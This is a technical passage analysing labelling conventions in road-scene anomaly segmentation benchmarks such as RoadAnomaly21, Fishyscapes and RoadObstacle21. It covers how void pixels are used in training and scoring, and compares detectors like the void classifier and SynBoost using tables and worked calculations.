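A cyclist is labeled as two known classes, *rider* and *bicycle*. Someone on horseback is also a *rider*, but the horse is labeled *dynamic*, which is not a known class. A perfect detector would flag the horse and give the person a low anomaly score.

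Horse-drawn carriages are a harder case. *Segment Me If You Can*, a short online introduction by the benchmark's designers, Chan, Lis and colleagues, gives a labelled example. The carriage and its horses together are the anomaly. Gaps inside the carriage and unknown objects in the background, such as parasols and a chair, are void.

The table covers both cases. The RoadAnomaly21 values for the carriage, its horses, the gaps in the carriage and the background chair come from that example. The other values are inferences from the class definitions and the labelling policy.

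| Part of the picture | Label under the Cityscapes definitions | Value in RoadAnomaly21 |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the saddle | rider | Not anomaly |
| Ridden horse | dynamic | Anomaly |
| Saddle and bridle | No rule | Probably anomaly, with the horse |
| Street visible through a loop of the reins | Same as the horse | Void |
| Person leading a horse on foot | person | Not anomaly |
| Horses pulling a carriage | dynamic | Anomaly |
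| Carriage | No class fits | Anomaly |
| Street visible between the wheel spokes | Same as the carriage | Void |
| Driver on an open seat | rider | Not anomaly |
| Passenger behind a carriage window | Same as the carriage | Anomaly, or void if the window counts as a gap |
| Chair in the background | dynamic | Void |

Chan and colleagues do not state how they label people on the carriage. The definition of *rider* covers drivers and passengers. Its examples do not include carriages, but a person on an open carriage plainly relies on a device to move. However, an annotator who outlined the whole group at once would include the driver in the anomaly.

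Including the rider in the anomaly can change a detector's score. Suppose a horse covers 30,000 pixels and its rider 10,000. A detector that flags the pair as one anomaly has a precision of 75% if the rider is a known class and 100% if the annotator included the rider in the anomaly. A detector that flags only the horse has perfect precision either way, but its recall drops to 75% if the anomaly includes the rider. The detector that better follows the written definitions would therefore score lower under the sloppier annotation.

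Cityscapes labels the space between two spokes as part of the wheel, whereas RoadAnomaly21 labels it void and leaves it out of the score. Void is the safer choice for a test because flagging the entire wheel and tracing each spoke are both defensible.

The chair in the last row has the same Cityscapes label as the horses, but the horses are an anomaly and the chair is void. The class definitions only show that neither object is on the class list. The annotators decide which unknown objects are of interest in a street scene, and Cityscapes has no rule for that decision.

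Vistas-NP, a test set of 11,167 street images from several countries, treats riders and their vehicles the opposite way. It holds out all human classes as anomalies, so a detector should flag a cyclist but not the bicycle. Bogdoll and colleagues explain that its designers wanted to avoid held-out classes that look like known ones, as trains look like buses in BDD-Anomaly.

### Vans, rickshaws, tractors and trailers

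Chan and colleagues call the boundary between cars, vans and rickshaws fuzzy, but the written definitions settle more of these cases than that suggests.

| Vehicle | Closest Cityscapes label | Result under RoadAnomaly21's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Van with cab and cargo space in one body | car | Not anomaly |
| Van with a separate box body | truck | Not anomaly |
| Campervan or motorhome | caravan | Anomaly |
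| Auto-rickshaw | None clearly | Anomaly or void |
| Farm tractor | truck, at a stretch | Anomaly or void |
| Golf cart | car, at a stretch | Unclear |
| Boat trailer behind a car | trailer | Anomaly |
| Boat trailer behind a pickup | truck | Not anomaly |

Vans that people sleep in are hard to classify as known or unknown. Cordts and colleagues define a caravan as a vehicle that contains living quarters or appears to, and *caravan* is not on the class list. Two vans of the same model can therefore get opposite labels because one has curtains and a raised roof. Ordinary vans don't cause this problem. An annotator may hesitate between *car* and *truck*, but both are known classes, so the pixel is *not anomaly* either way.

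The class definitions give little help with rickshaws. The definition of *car* lists vehicle types and adds a rule about the body shape of vans, but it doesn't specify a number of wheels or require doors, so an annotator can only judge how much a rickshaw resembles a car. Under the labelling policy of RoadAnomaly21, a rickshaw could be an anomaly because it is hard to assign to a class, or void because it is ambiguous. Chan and colleagues must have labelled at least some rickshaws as anomalies, because they list them with jet skis and carriages among the vehicles that are difficult for detectors. Laskar and colleagues, by contrast, made rickshaws void because they are so common in India, a reason unrelated to the wording of any class.

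The tractor raises a similar problem. It is a heavy motor vehicle with a cab and could pass as a *truck* on a broad reading, but the class definition does not mention farm machinery. Chan and colleagues include a tractor scene among their example results and comment that tractors do not appear in Cityscapes. This supports labelling it an anomaly only if an anomaly is something unseen. Under the policy they set out, a more relevant reason would be that no class definition clearly covers a tractor.

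A trailer's label depends on how the annotator labels the tractor pulling it. If the tractor is labeled *truck*, the trailer is also labeled *truck*, which is a known class. Otherwise, the trailer gets the separate *trailer* label and counts as an anomaly.

The label for a boat trailer also depends on the towing vehicle, but here there is no doubt about what that vehicle is. Bogdoll and colleagues mention a boat trailer as one of the unknown vehicles in RoadAnomaly21. Behind an SUV or alone at the roadside, it falls under *trailer*, and the anomaly label is correct. But pickups belong to *truck*, and trucks include their trailers, so the same trailer behind a pickup would be part of a known class. The definitions are clear in each case, but the result is odd because a detector that looks only at the boat and its trailer cannot label both pictures correctly.

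A golf cart is small, has four wheels and carries passengers, which suggests *car*. Its open sides do not rule that out, because Cityscapes counts convertibles as cars. But the definition lists jeeps and SUVs, which most people would have called cars anyway, so Cordts and colleagues are less likely to have meant the class to include everything with a motor and seats. The people in the cart are easier to classify, since they count as *rider* for the same reason as people in a convertible.

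It is debatable whether a benchmark should penalize a model for calling a tractor a truck. The model has identified a large vehicle, and a driving system that keeps its distance from trucks would do the same for the tractor. But tractors drive slowly and may carry equipment that sticks out to the side, so a system that treats one as a truck could misjudge its speed and width. RoadAnomaly21 gives this error the same weight per pixel as labelling a cow *person*, which is a worse mistake.

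### Traffic cones and tents

Cones could be labeled *traffic sign* or *dynamic*. They mark closed lanes for drivers, much like the warning reflector posts included in the *traffic sign* class. But a cone has no front panel, and often a building contractor puts it there instead of a public authority. It is also easy to move, which fits *dynamic* well. On balance, *dynamic* seems the better label, and Chan and colleagues count cones as anomalies, as do Laskar and colleagues.

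Tents are also anomalies in RoadAnomaly21, but the definitions support this label less well. *Building* covers structures that shelter people, and the examples include car ports and bus stops, so a building does not need permanent walls. An annotator who applied this definition literally could label a tent *building* and therefore *not anomaly*. Most people would not call a tent a building, and the model has probably seen few or no tents during training, but neither argument is based on the written definition.

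### The mix of objects in RoadAnomaly21

Disputes about single objects matter more or less depending on how many of each kind a test set contains. Chan and colleagues divide the 100 test images of RoadAnomaly21 as follows:

| Anomalies in the image | Images |
|---|---|
| Only animals | 59 |
| Only vehicles | 23 |
| Animals and vehicles | 7 |
| Other objects, such as cones and tents | 11 |

Two thirds of the images contain an animal. The animals include elephants, cows and horses, according to Bogdoll and colleagues, and the vehicles include an aeroplane. The other objects include a piano.

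A headline AP on this test set therefore largely measures how well a detector finds animals. If the seven mixed images are left out and each remaining image contributes the same number of anomaly pixels, a detector that found every animal and nothing else would have a recall of 63%, compared with 37% for one that found everything except the animals. The real proportions may differ, because Chan and colleagues pool the pixels of all images and do not publish how many belong to each category. Anomaly regions range in size from 122 to 883,319 pixels.

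FPR95 responds differently because its threshold lets a detector miss only 5% of the anomaly pixels. In the same simplified calculation, cones, tents and other objects make up 12% of those pixels. If the detector gives most of that 12% low scores, the threshold has to drop until it catches enough of them to reach 95%, however well the detector handles animals. The strongest method that Chan and colleagues tested fits this pattern, with an FPR95 of 7% on the animal images but 15% on the whole set.

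The large share of animals probably overstates how common they are among unexpected objects on real roads. Chan and colleagues describe the pictures as a random sample of openly licensed web images that show a street scene with at least one anomaly and are of good enough quality. Even a fair sample of such images would be biased towards animals, because people are more likely to photograph and share an elephant on a road than a lost exhaust pipe.

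Animals are also prominent in other test sets. Six of the 12 pasted classes in Fishyscapes Static are animals. In WD-Pascal, a set of 70 images that Bogdoll and colleagues describe, the only anomalies are animals cut out of Pascal VOC photographs and pasted into street scenes. BDD-Anomaly has no animals among its anomaly classes. A method that does well on RoadAnomaly21 and Fishyscapes Static but badly on BDD-Anomaly might simply be better at detecting animals than vehicles.

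### Review and agreement between annotators

The researchers and university assistants on regular salaries annotated RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21, drawing the outlines with a tool called LabelMe. Chan and colleagues had at least three people review each image, but they acknowledge that the annotations may still contain errors. They do not report how often the reviewers disagreed, or whether each reviewer judged the image before seeing the others' judgments.

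Without such a figure, it is hard to know what the review achieved. Three people should catch a forgotten object or a badly drawn outline, but they are less likely to catch a doubtful convention they all share, such as the assumption that tractors are obviously not trucks.

For Cityscapes, Cordts and colleagues found that two annotators agreed on 96% of all pixels, or 98% after excluding void. The 98% figure is less relevant to anomalies because it can leave out disagreements about them. If one annotator labels a golf cart *car* and the other labels it *dynamic*, a void class, the exclusion removes the whole golf cart from the count.

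The two percentages also give a rough estimate of how common such cases are. The annotators disagreed on 4% of all pixels. They disagreed on 2% of the pixels that neither had marked void, so those disagreements cover at most 2% of all pixels. Allowing for rounding, at least about half of the disagreement therefore involved pixels that one annotator had marked void. Much of this probably concerns object edges, distant clutter and odd strips of ground. Still, the annotators apparently disagreed at least as much about whether something belonged to any class as about which class it belonged to.

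Reports of label errors in the anomaly test sets give examples and corrections but no error rates. *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* describes a rubbish bin in Lost and Found that the detector flagged but the annotators had not marked, so a reasonable detection counted as a false alarm. The Cityscapes definitions class both movable bins and dogs as *dynamic*.

Chan and colleagues count 262 separate anomaly regions in RoadAnomaly21 in their main results but 259 in an analysis by size, and they do not explain the difference. Outsiders cannot check which is right because the test labels are secret. They can inspect only the ten validation images, which contain 16 regions.

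## Void pixels in training and testing

Annotators use void for pixels they cannot assign to a class and for pixels that nobody wants to score. Researchers then do three separate things with these pixels, all under the same name:

| Use of void | Stage | Effect on a suitcase marked void |
|---|---|---|
| Left out of the loss | Training the segmentation model | The model gets no correction for its prediction there |
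| Left out of the score | Testing the detector | Neither a detection nor a miss there counts |
| Outlier data | Training the detector | The suitcase serves as an example of the unknown |

A project can treat void pixels differently in training and testing. Blum and colleagues, for instance, trained some of their detectors with Cityscapes void pixels as outlier data, but excluded Cityscapes void from the score on Fishyscapes Static. Saying that a team "ignored void" is therefore incomplete without specifying whether it did so in training or testing.

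### What a network learns from a pixel with no loss

The usual training loss only sums over pixels with a known class. For such a pixel, the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's value z_c for class c is

(p_c − t_c) / N

where p_c is the softmax share, t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and N is the number of labelled pixels. Suppose the network gives a pixel a share of 0.7 for *car* and 0.2 for *person*. If the correct class is *person*, the derivatives are 0.7/N for *car* and −0.8/N for *person*, so the next update pushes the first value down and the second up. If the pixel is void, all 19 derivatives are zero. The network could give *car* a share of 0.99 there, or give every class 1/19, and the loss would be the same.

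The suitcase still has some influence on training. A segmentation network computes its output at each pixel from a large patch of the image around it, so the suitcase's colours and edges enter the calculation for the pavement next to it. If the network mislabels that pavement, the correction changes weights that also processed the suitcase. Over many images, the network becomes better at labelling the surroundings of luggage, bins and dogs. It applies the same weights to the objects themselves but has no training target there, so its output depends on which known class their features resemble.

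Training also does nothing to stop a neighbouring label from spreading over a void object. A network that continues *sidewalk* across the suitcase is not penalised, provided it labels the real pavement correctly. An undecided output is never rewarded, because every labelled pixel pulls the share of one class towards 1 and no pixel pulls the shares towards each other. This helps explain why models can be confident about void objects that were in their training images.

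### Whether void objects count as seen

Chan and colleagues hold that void regions are "not strictly anomalies since they are seen during training". *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* counts them as anomalies because void covers objects that belong to no training class, which "falls within the definition of an anomaly". Both papers date from 2021 and share two authors, Hermann Blum and Roland Siegwart. They disagree because "anomaly" can mean either an object outside the training classes or an object not seen during training, and void objects fit only the first meaning.

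The arguments are the same as for caravans. Exposure in training makes a good result on a bin weaker evidence about a giraffe, but a wrong label for the bin is still wrong, and nobody ever told the network what a bin is. How much the exposure matters depends on how the detector works:

| Detector | What training does with a void suitcase | Likely effect on its anomaly score |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | Sets no target for its pixels | Could go either way |
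| Embedding density | Counts its features as normal data, unless the developer removes them | Lower |
| Detector with void as outlier data | Presents it as an example of the unknown | Higher |

Embedding density, a method from Blum and colleagues, estimates how common a pixel's internal features are in the training data and flags pixels whose features are rare. If void pixels stay in that data, the features of void objects such as caravans and bins count as more common, which makes those objects harder to detect. Having seen an object in training is therefore not always an unfair advantage. Blum and colleagues computed the features on all Cityscapes training images and do not mention removing void pixels. However, they count 22 million feature vectors from a layer with one vector per 16 × 16 pixels, while a full grid over 2,975 images would give about 24 million. They may have dropped some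 positions, possibly the void ones.

The rules of the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* benchmark do not settle the matter. Chan and colleagues recommend a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes but leave the choice of network and training data to the participants. They also allow outlier data, meaning any data whose labels differ in meaning from the Cityscapes classes, and void pixels fit that description.

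### What the test sets leave out

Chan and colleagues publish the percentages of anomaly and normal pixels for several test sets, and the remaining pixels are void. For Fishyscapes Static, Blum and colleagues give pixel counts of about 45 million anomalous and 1.8 billion normal. These allow a rougher estimate of the void share if the 1,000 test images have the Cityscapes size of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels.

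| Test set | Pixels left out of the score | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 4.0% | Ambiguous regions, some background objects, gaps inside anomalies |
| Fishyscapes Static | About 12% | Background with a void label in Cityscapes |
| BDD-Anomaly | 17.9% | Presumably pixels without a class in BDD100K |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 18.6% | Anything outside the Cityscapes classes, apart from the hazards |
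| RoadObstacle21 | 60.8% | Everything off the road |
| Lost and Found, NoKnown | 84.6% | Everything except the hazards and a coarsely marked road |

These percentages depend on which parts of the image were labeled or evaluated, so they do not measure how unsure the annotators were. In RoadObstacle21, 61% is void because it lies outside the chosen region of interest, and most of it would be easy to label. In Lost and Found, 85% is void because the original annotators left that part of the scene unlabeled. The figure for Fishyscapes Static includes the visible part of the recording car, which appears in every Cityscapes image and is not ambiguous.

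Blum and colleagues exclude Cityscapes void pixels because they "may be borderline OoD" (out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data). This is a good reason for excluding an advertising pillar or a strip of odd ground, which could pass as either normal or anomalous, but it fits a caravan or a dog less well. The exclusion does keep the test fair in one respect, because it avoids penalizing a detector that reasonably flags a real dog in the background.

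The labeling policy for RoadAnomaly21 contradicts itself, at least as Chan and colleagues word it. Annotators label a region as *anomaly* if they cannot clearly assign it to any Cityscapes class, and as *void* if it is ambiguous. But a region they cannot clearly assign to a class is ambiguous, so both rules apply to it. An annotator following the instructions could therefore give a rickshaw either label, and a reviewer would have no written grounds for overruling the choice.

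Moving one word would fix the policy by making *anomaly* cover regions that clearly cannot belong to any class, leaving void for regions where annotators are unsure. A cow would then be an anomaly and a rickshaw would be void. Chan and colleagues probably meant this, because their example of an ambiguous case is a strong shift away from the look of Cityscapes. After such a shift, an object may well belong to a known class but look unlike anything in the training images. However, the void share is only 4% and also has to cover the gaps and the background objects that are clear but of no interest, which suggests that the annotators rarely used the label for doubtful objects.

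Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *OoDIS*, give some idea of how annotators handle such regions in practice. They relabelled the anomalies in RoadAnomaly21, RoadObstacle21 and Fishyscapes Lost and Found so that each animal or object has its own outline, and Matthias Rottmann worked on both this benchmark and *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. They describe their void regions as ambiguous ones "for which a class cannot be defined" and list four common cases in Cityscapes:

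- *Bridges* have their own label in Cityscapes, so an annotator can name them without hesitation. They are void only because the label is not among the 19 evaluation classes.
- *Backs of street signs* fall outside *traffic sign*, whose definition covers only the front.
- *Advertisement posts* resemble signs and poles, but a public authority did not put them up to inform road users.
- *Dark regions* are ambiguous in the plain sense, since nobody can tell what is there.

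Only the dark regions are hard to see. The other three are recognisable objects that the class list does not cover. Read literally, the RoadAnomaly21 policy would count the back of a sign as an anomaly. Voiding it is sensible because the object is ordinary and harmless, not because its class is uncertain, and no driver would want an alarm for every sign that faces the other way.

Nekrasov and colleagues, following Chan and colleagues, mark gaps inside complex anomalies as void, even though the road visible through them may be perfectly recognisable.

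Void regions also affect scores differently when the unit of scoring is an object. In the pixel metrics, if half of a false alarm lies on void and half on a house front, the half on the house front still counts as an error. Nekrasov and colleagues instead discard cases that overlap significantly with void regions, so an entire predicted object can drop out of the score.

### The void classifier

The most direct way to use void pixels as outlier data is to give the network a twentieth output. Blum and colleagues trained a network like this in 2019 and called it a *void classifier*. The training loss now includes the void pixels, with *void* as their correct class, so calling a suitcase *car* finally has a cost. At test time the anomaly score of a pixel is the softmax share of the extra class:

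p_void = exp(z₂₀) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₂₀)]

Blum and colleagues tried two other ways of training on the same pixels. In one, the network keeps its 19 outputs but learns to give every class an equal share at void pixels. The anomaly score is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are equal. In the other, a *Dirichlet* network predicts a distribution over possible shares, which training makes sharply peaked for known classes and flat for void. All values in the table below are percentages. The last column gives the overlap between predicted and true regions for the known classes on the Cityscapes validation images, and the other columns give results on the Fishyscapes test sets.

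| Use of void pixels | AP, Lost and Found | AP, Static | FPR95, Lost and Found | FPR95, Static | Overlap, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (softmax entropy) | 2.9 | 15.4 | 44.8 | 39.8 | 80.3 |
| Even shares | 1.7 | 27.5 | 30.6 | 23.6 | 79.0 |
| Void classifier | 10.3 | 45.0 | 22.1 | 19.4 | 70.4 |
| Dirichlet network | 34.3 | 31.3 | 47.4 | 84.6 | 70.5 |

The void classifier beats the untrained entropy score on both sets and both metrics, so void pixels contain some useful information about unfamiliar objects. But it loses ten points of ordinary segmentation accuracy, probably because much of void looks like a known class. Odd ground resembles *road*, and a bridge resembles *wall* or *building*. Accuracy falls when the network assigns *void* to real road or wall pixels that it would otherwise have classified correctly.

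Fishyscapes Static is also a favourable test for this method. Its backgrounds are Cityscapes photographs, and a void classifier ought to flag the caravans and bins in them because it was trained to. Those pixels are also void in the test, so flagging them doesn't count against it.

Chan and colleagues tested the void classifier on several datasets in 2021. For four of them, the table compares it with two methods that use the same underlying segmentation network but no outlier data. MC dropout runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. The chance level is the prevalence.

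| Test set | Chance level | AP, void classifier | AP, MC dropout | AP, embedding density | FPR95, void classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 14.4 | 36.8 | 28.9 | 37.5 | 63.5 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 0.3 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 8.9 | 15.3 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 0.3 | 9.2 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 41.5 |
| Lost and Found, NoKnown | 0.8 | 4.4 | 36.2 | 61.7 | 47.0 |

On the first three sets, the void classifier is at least competitive with methods trained without examples of the unknown, but this is a weak result because it was trained with them. It does much worse on Lost and Found, where it found only 20 of the 1,709 labelled regions, even though Chan and colleagues counted a region as found once a little over a quarter of it matched.

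Comparing these figures with the plain softmax score is less informative because the networks differ. Chan and colleagues note that all three methods in the table do better than softmax on RoadAnomaly21 but worse on RoadObstacle21, where softmax has an AP of 15.7%. However, they ran softmax on a newer network with an overlap of 90.3% on Cityscapes, while the three methods use an older one with 80.3%. The older network, rather than void pixels, may explain why the three methods do worse than softmax on RoadObstacle21.

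The older network does not explain the void classifier's poor result on Lost and Found, where the other two methods that use it do well. The result is also odd because the void classifier scored 11.7% on the Fishyscapes frames, which come from the same recordings. Differences in how the ground is labeled may explain it. *Parking* is a void label in Cityscapes, so a void classifier learns to treat parking areas as unknown, and Blum and colleagues report that some of the Lost and Found recordings come from large parking lots. The original annotators coarsely marked the drivable surface as road, so any alarm there would count as false. In the Fishyscapes labels, ground outside the Cityscapes classes is void, so the same alarms would not be penalized. This explanation is a guess, because Chan and colleagues do not test it and the two sets use different frames.

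The void classifier's results by type of anomaly in RoadAnomaly21 also seem to depend on what void contains. Its AP is 42.3% and its FPR95 is 39.2% on images with only vehicles, compared with 32.2% and 66.9% on images with only animals. No other method in the comparison has such a large gap in FPR95 in favour of vehicles. Caravans and trailers are void in Cityscapes and look much like carriages or jet skis on trailers, whereas the few animals in the training images are probably small dogs. The difference is in the expected direction, but the evidence is thin because there are only 23 vehicle images.

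Void is a poor random sample of the unknown because it contains what German streets contain beyond the 19 classes, which is mostly clutter, ground and structures, along with technical labels such as the recording car. Blum and colleagues do not state whether they removed the technical labels before training. If they did not, the classifier partly learned to recognise a car bonnet at the bottom of the picture. They chose void over the more varied Pascal VOC because the pasted test objects come from Pascal VOC, and a detector should not be trained on the test anomalies. Later developers mostly took their outliers from other photo datasets, which has overlap problems of its own.

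### Void objects as training examples for SynBoost

Void pixels may still be useful for training even if a void classifier performs poorly. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* introduced SynBoost, which uses them in another way. A segmentation network first labels the image. A second network generates a new street scene from the labels alone, and a third compares the generated image with the photograph. If the segmentation network labels a suitcase as *person*, the generated image shows a person where the photograph shows a suitcase, and the comparison network should flag the difference.

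The comparison network needs training examples of such differences. The earlier *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* created them artificially by changing the class of randomly chosen objects in the correct label maps. This imitates an anomaly that the segmentation network assigns entirely to one wrong class. But the network can also split a real anomaly into a patchwork of several classes or label it as road, and swapped labels imitate neither error. All three errors occur on void objects in the training images, because the segmentation network was trained without a loss on those pixels and its output there is unconstrained. SynBoost therefore also trains the comparison network on void objects, labelled as anomalies.

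The table shows how much each part of the method contributes on the public Fishyscapes validation images. Each row adds one component to the row above. The values are percentages, given as means and standard deviations over five training runs.

| Version | AP, Lost and Found | AP, Static | FPR95, Lost and Found | FPR95, Static |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped labels only | 15 ± 5 | 14 ± 4 | 63 ± 12 | 57 ± 11 |
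| + void objects | 39 ± 9 | 38 ± 8 | 64 ± 10 | 51 ± 4 |
| + uncertainty maps as input | 58 ± 9 | 57 ± 6 | 66 ± 8 | 41 ± 12 |
| + average with uncertainty maps | 55 ± 5 | 62 ± 5 | 40 ± 5 | 26 ± 1 |

The void objects more than double AP on both sets. This is the clearest evidence of their value, because the rest of the method stays the same. FPR95 hardly changes, apparently because the void examples helped the network rank the easier anomalies above the background but did little for the hardest ones, which determine FPR95. Averaging the result with simple measures of the segmentation network's uncertainty helped much more with the hardest anomalies.

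In the tests by Chan and colleagues, SynBoost reached an AP of 56.4% on RoadAnomaly21, 64.9% on the Fishyscapes validation set, 70.3% on RoadObstacle21 and 81.8% on Lost and Found NoKnown. A method that learns from Cityscapes void can therefore score far above the void classifier's 4.4% on the last of these. SynBoost's use of void does not explain the whole difference, because it has other advantages, including a newer segmentation network. SynBoost also leaves the segmentation network unchanged, so it loses no accuracy on the known classes.

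Methods that train on void pixels are limited by their dependence on the annotators. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* reports no result for StreetHazards because its method, SynBoost, needs both a void class and labels for individual objects, and the StreetHazards training set has neither.

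## Unknown objects off the road

*Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* defines an anomaly as "any object which does not belong to the training classes". Under this definition, a parasol on a café terrace is as much an anomaly as a mattress in the driving lane. Most benchmark designers also consider whether an unknown object matters to a driver, and they exclude many that don't from scoring.

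### How designers decide what matters

In RoadAnomaly21, annotators use their judgement to decide which objects count as anomalies. Chan and colleagues label objects as void if they are "not the main anomalies of interest" in a street scene, such as the parasols and chair behind the carriage in their labelled example. Chan and colleagues give no distance or size at which the background begins. The same chair would presumably be an anomaly if it stood in the carriage's path, so its label depends on the rest of the scene.

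In Fishyscapes Lost and Found, Blum and colleagues label every unknown object as void except the hazards that the recording team placed on the road. A crate outside a garage is therefore void, even if an identical crate placed on the road counts as an anomaly. Applying this rule takes little judgement, but it only works for staged recordings.

Fishyscapes Static does not require its pasted objects to be relevant to driving. Blum and colleagues wanted every pixel outside the recording car to be about equally likely to be anomalous, so a bird in the sky or a sofa against a house front counts fully as an anomaly. This fits poorly with their description of the benchmark as a test for "anomalous objects in front of the vehicle". One advantage is that a detector gains little from learning to expect anomalies on the road.

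The table applies the rules to four objects. The RoadAnomaly21 entries for the chair, parasol and street light come from examples by Chan and colleagues, and the rest are inferences from the published rules.

| Object | RoadAnomaly21 | Fishyscapes Static | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair on a terrace | Void | Anomaly if pasted, void if real | Void | Void |
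| Parasol on a terrace | Void | Void | Void | Void |
| Street light | Void | Void or not anomaly | Void or not anomaly | Void |
| Bird in the sky | Unclear | Anomaly if pasted, void if real | Void | Void |

The street light is only partly unknown, since its post could count as *pole*. The bird is harder to classify under RoadAnomaly21's policy. Animals are anomalies there, but a distant bird is also a background object that poses no danger, and the policy does not specify which of these facts should decide its label.

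Labeling unknown objects off the road as void is the cautious choice, but it probably makes detectors look somewhat better at finding unknown objects than they are. Background objects tend to be small in the image, and Chan and colleagues found that all the methods they tested had trouble with small anomalies.

### Arguments for and against scoring only the road

If a benchmark scores only the road, its designers don't have to decide which background objects count as anomalies. Chan and colleagues justify their obstacle track by the practical need to check that the road ahead is clear, whatever might be blocking it. A detector that flags every parasol in a shopping street gives the driving system nothing to act on. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing detectors for finding anomalies "irrelevant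 to autonomous driving tasks".

One objection to road-only scoring is that an object's position in a single photograph is a poor guide to the danger it poses. A dog on the pavement can be in the lane a second later, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres in that second. A defender could answer that the detector will flag the dog once it steps onto the road, and that an earlier alarm would not show where the dog was heading, which is for another part of the system to predict. This answer is fair for chairs and parasols, which rarely move, but weak for animals, because the system can only predict the movement of objects it has detected. Designers could score off-road animals and mark off-road furniture as void, but annotators would then have to classify unknown objects again.

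The other main advantage of scoring only the road is that annotators don't have to classify objects. They only separate road surface from everything else, so it doesn't matter whether a rickshaw is a kind of car. Chan and colleagues added the obstacle track partly because such classes are ambiguous. But annotators must decide exactly where the road ends, which is sometimes just as hard.

The best argument for scoring the whole image is that the model makes the same error wherever the object is. If it confidently labels a parasol *vegetation*, its confidence is unreliable, and it may be just as wrong about an unfamiliar object in the lane. Blum and colleagues built Fishyscapes to evaluate uncertainty estimates, and an error on a terrace is useful evidence for that purpose. But the same error can have very different consequences depending on where the object is. If house fronts fill more of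 the picture than the road, pixel metrics over the whole image give them more weight, and somebody choosing a detector for a car could reasonably want the road to count more.

Blum and colleagues also consider a road-only test too easy, because objects differ clearly from the road in texture but are harder to tell apart from buildings. How easy such a test is depends on the roads. Embedding density, for example, does far better on the filtered Lost and Found images than on RoadObstacle21, although both tests score only the road. Chan and colleagues attribute the poor results of methods like this one to the variety of road surfaces in RoadObstacle21.

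### The edge of the road in RoadObstacle21

RoadObstacle21 labels the drivable area as *not obstacle* and any object "visually enclosed in the drivable area" as *obstacle*. Everything outside the road is void, and so are gaps inside obstacles. Chan and colleagues show a basket on the road whose gap they leave out of the score. The policy has no separate rule for kerbs or verges, so some of the values below are inferences.

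| Part of the picture | Value in RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|
| Tyre in the middle of the lane | Obstacle |
| Patch of road in a different colour | Not obstacle |
| Gap in a basket on the road | Void |
| Bin on the pavement | Void |
| Kerb or grass verge | Void, if the annotator does not count it as road |
| Branch reaching into the lane from the verge | Unclear |

A branch lying partly on the road could damage a car, but road does not enclose it. An annotator could mark the whole branch as an obstacle, only the part over the road, or none of it. Chan and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by placing the objects themselves and making sure road pixels surrounded them. This makes the labels cleaner, but the benchmark rarely tests hazards that straddle the road's edge. In ISSU, Laskar and colleagues include objects within two metres of the road, which covers more of these hazards but requires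 annotators to estimate distances from a photograph.

"Visually enclosed" also describes the picture, not the ground. A tall object in the middle of the lane can hide the far end of the road, so that its top borders on trees or sky. On flat ground, an object of height h at distance d hides the ground behind it up to a distance of

d′ = d · H / (H − h)

where H is the height of the camera and h is smaller than H. Road can enclose the object in the picture only if it remains visible beyond d′. Take a camera at 1.4 metres and an object 20 metres away. A tree stump 0.4 metres high needs at least 28 metres of road, and a one-metre box needs 70. Anything taller than the camera rises above the horizon, so road can never enclose it.

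Taken literally, the rule would exclude a standing adult or a large cow in the lane. An annotator would surely mark the cow anyway, but the wording works best for low objects such as the stuffed toys and tree stumps that Chan and colleagues used.

### Whole-image and road-only results

*Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis* compares the two ways of scoring on the same photographs from the Lost and Found test set, leaving out 17 frames that lack annotations. The first evaluation covers the whole image except the recording car and artefacts at the image boundary. The second covers only the pixels that the dataset marks as obstacle or free road.

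The table shows the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve with two segmentation networks, Bayesian SegNet and PSP Net. This area is the probability that a random anomaly pixel gets a higher score than a random normal pixel, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Method | SegNet, whole image | SegNet, road only | PSP Net, whole image | PSP Net, road only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
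| Resynthesis, full version | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Without the predicted labels as input | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Without the generated image as input | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Road autoencoder | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Uncertainty | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The road autoencoder is a small network that learns to reconstruct 8×8-pixel patches of empty road and flags patches that it reconstructs badly. It does not use either segmentation network. The uncertainty method is MC dropout for SegNet. For PSP Net, it measures how much the predictions of four separately trained copies vary.

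Nine of the ten results improve when only the road is evaluated. The paper concludes that telling anomalies from road is easier than finding them in the entire scene, which supports Blum and colleagues' view. The road autoencoder ranks fourth on the whole image but second, or tied for second with PSP Net, on the road. It has learned only what road looks like, so it has no basis for classing a tree or a window as normal. Its area drops to 0.59 on the Road Anomaly photographs, which the paper attributes to road textures unlike those in Cityscapes.

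The exception is the PSP Net uncertainty score, which falls from 0.67 to 0.57. Some arithmetic helps explain this. The anomaly pixels are the same in both evaluations, so the whole-image area is a weighted average:

A_whole = w · A_road + (1 − w) · A_off-road

where w is the road's share of the normal pixels. From the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues publish for a filtered version of the test set, w should be about a sixth. The off-road areas with PSP Net are then about 0.80 for full resynthesis, 0.72 for the road autoencoder and 0.69 for uncertainty. The four copies of PSP Net apparently disagree about ordinary road nearly as much as about the hazards, but they disagree less about the rest of the scene. Since about five sixths of the normal pixels are off the road, the whole-image result largely hides this weakness.

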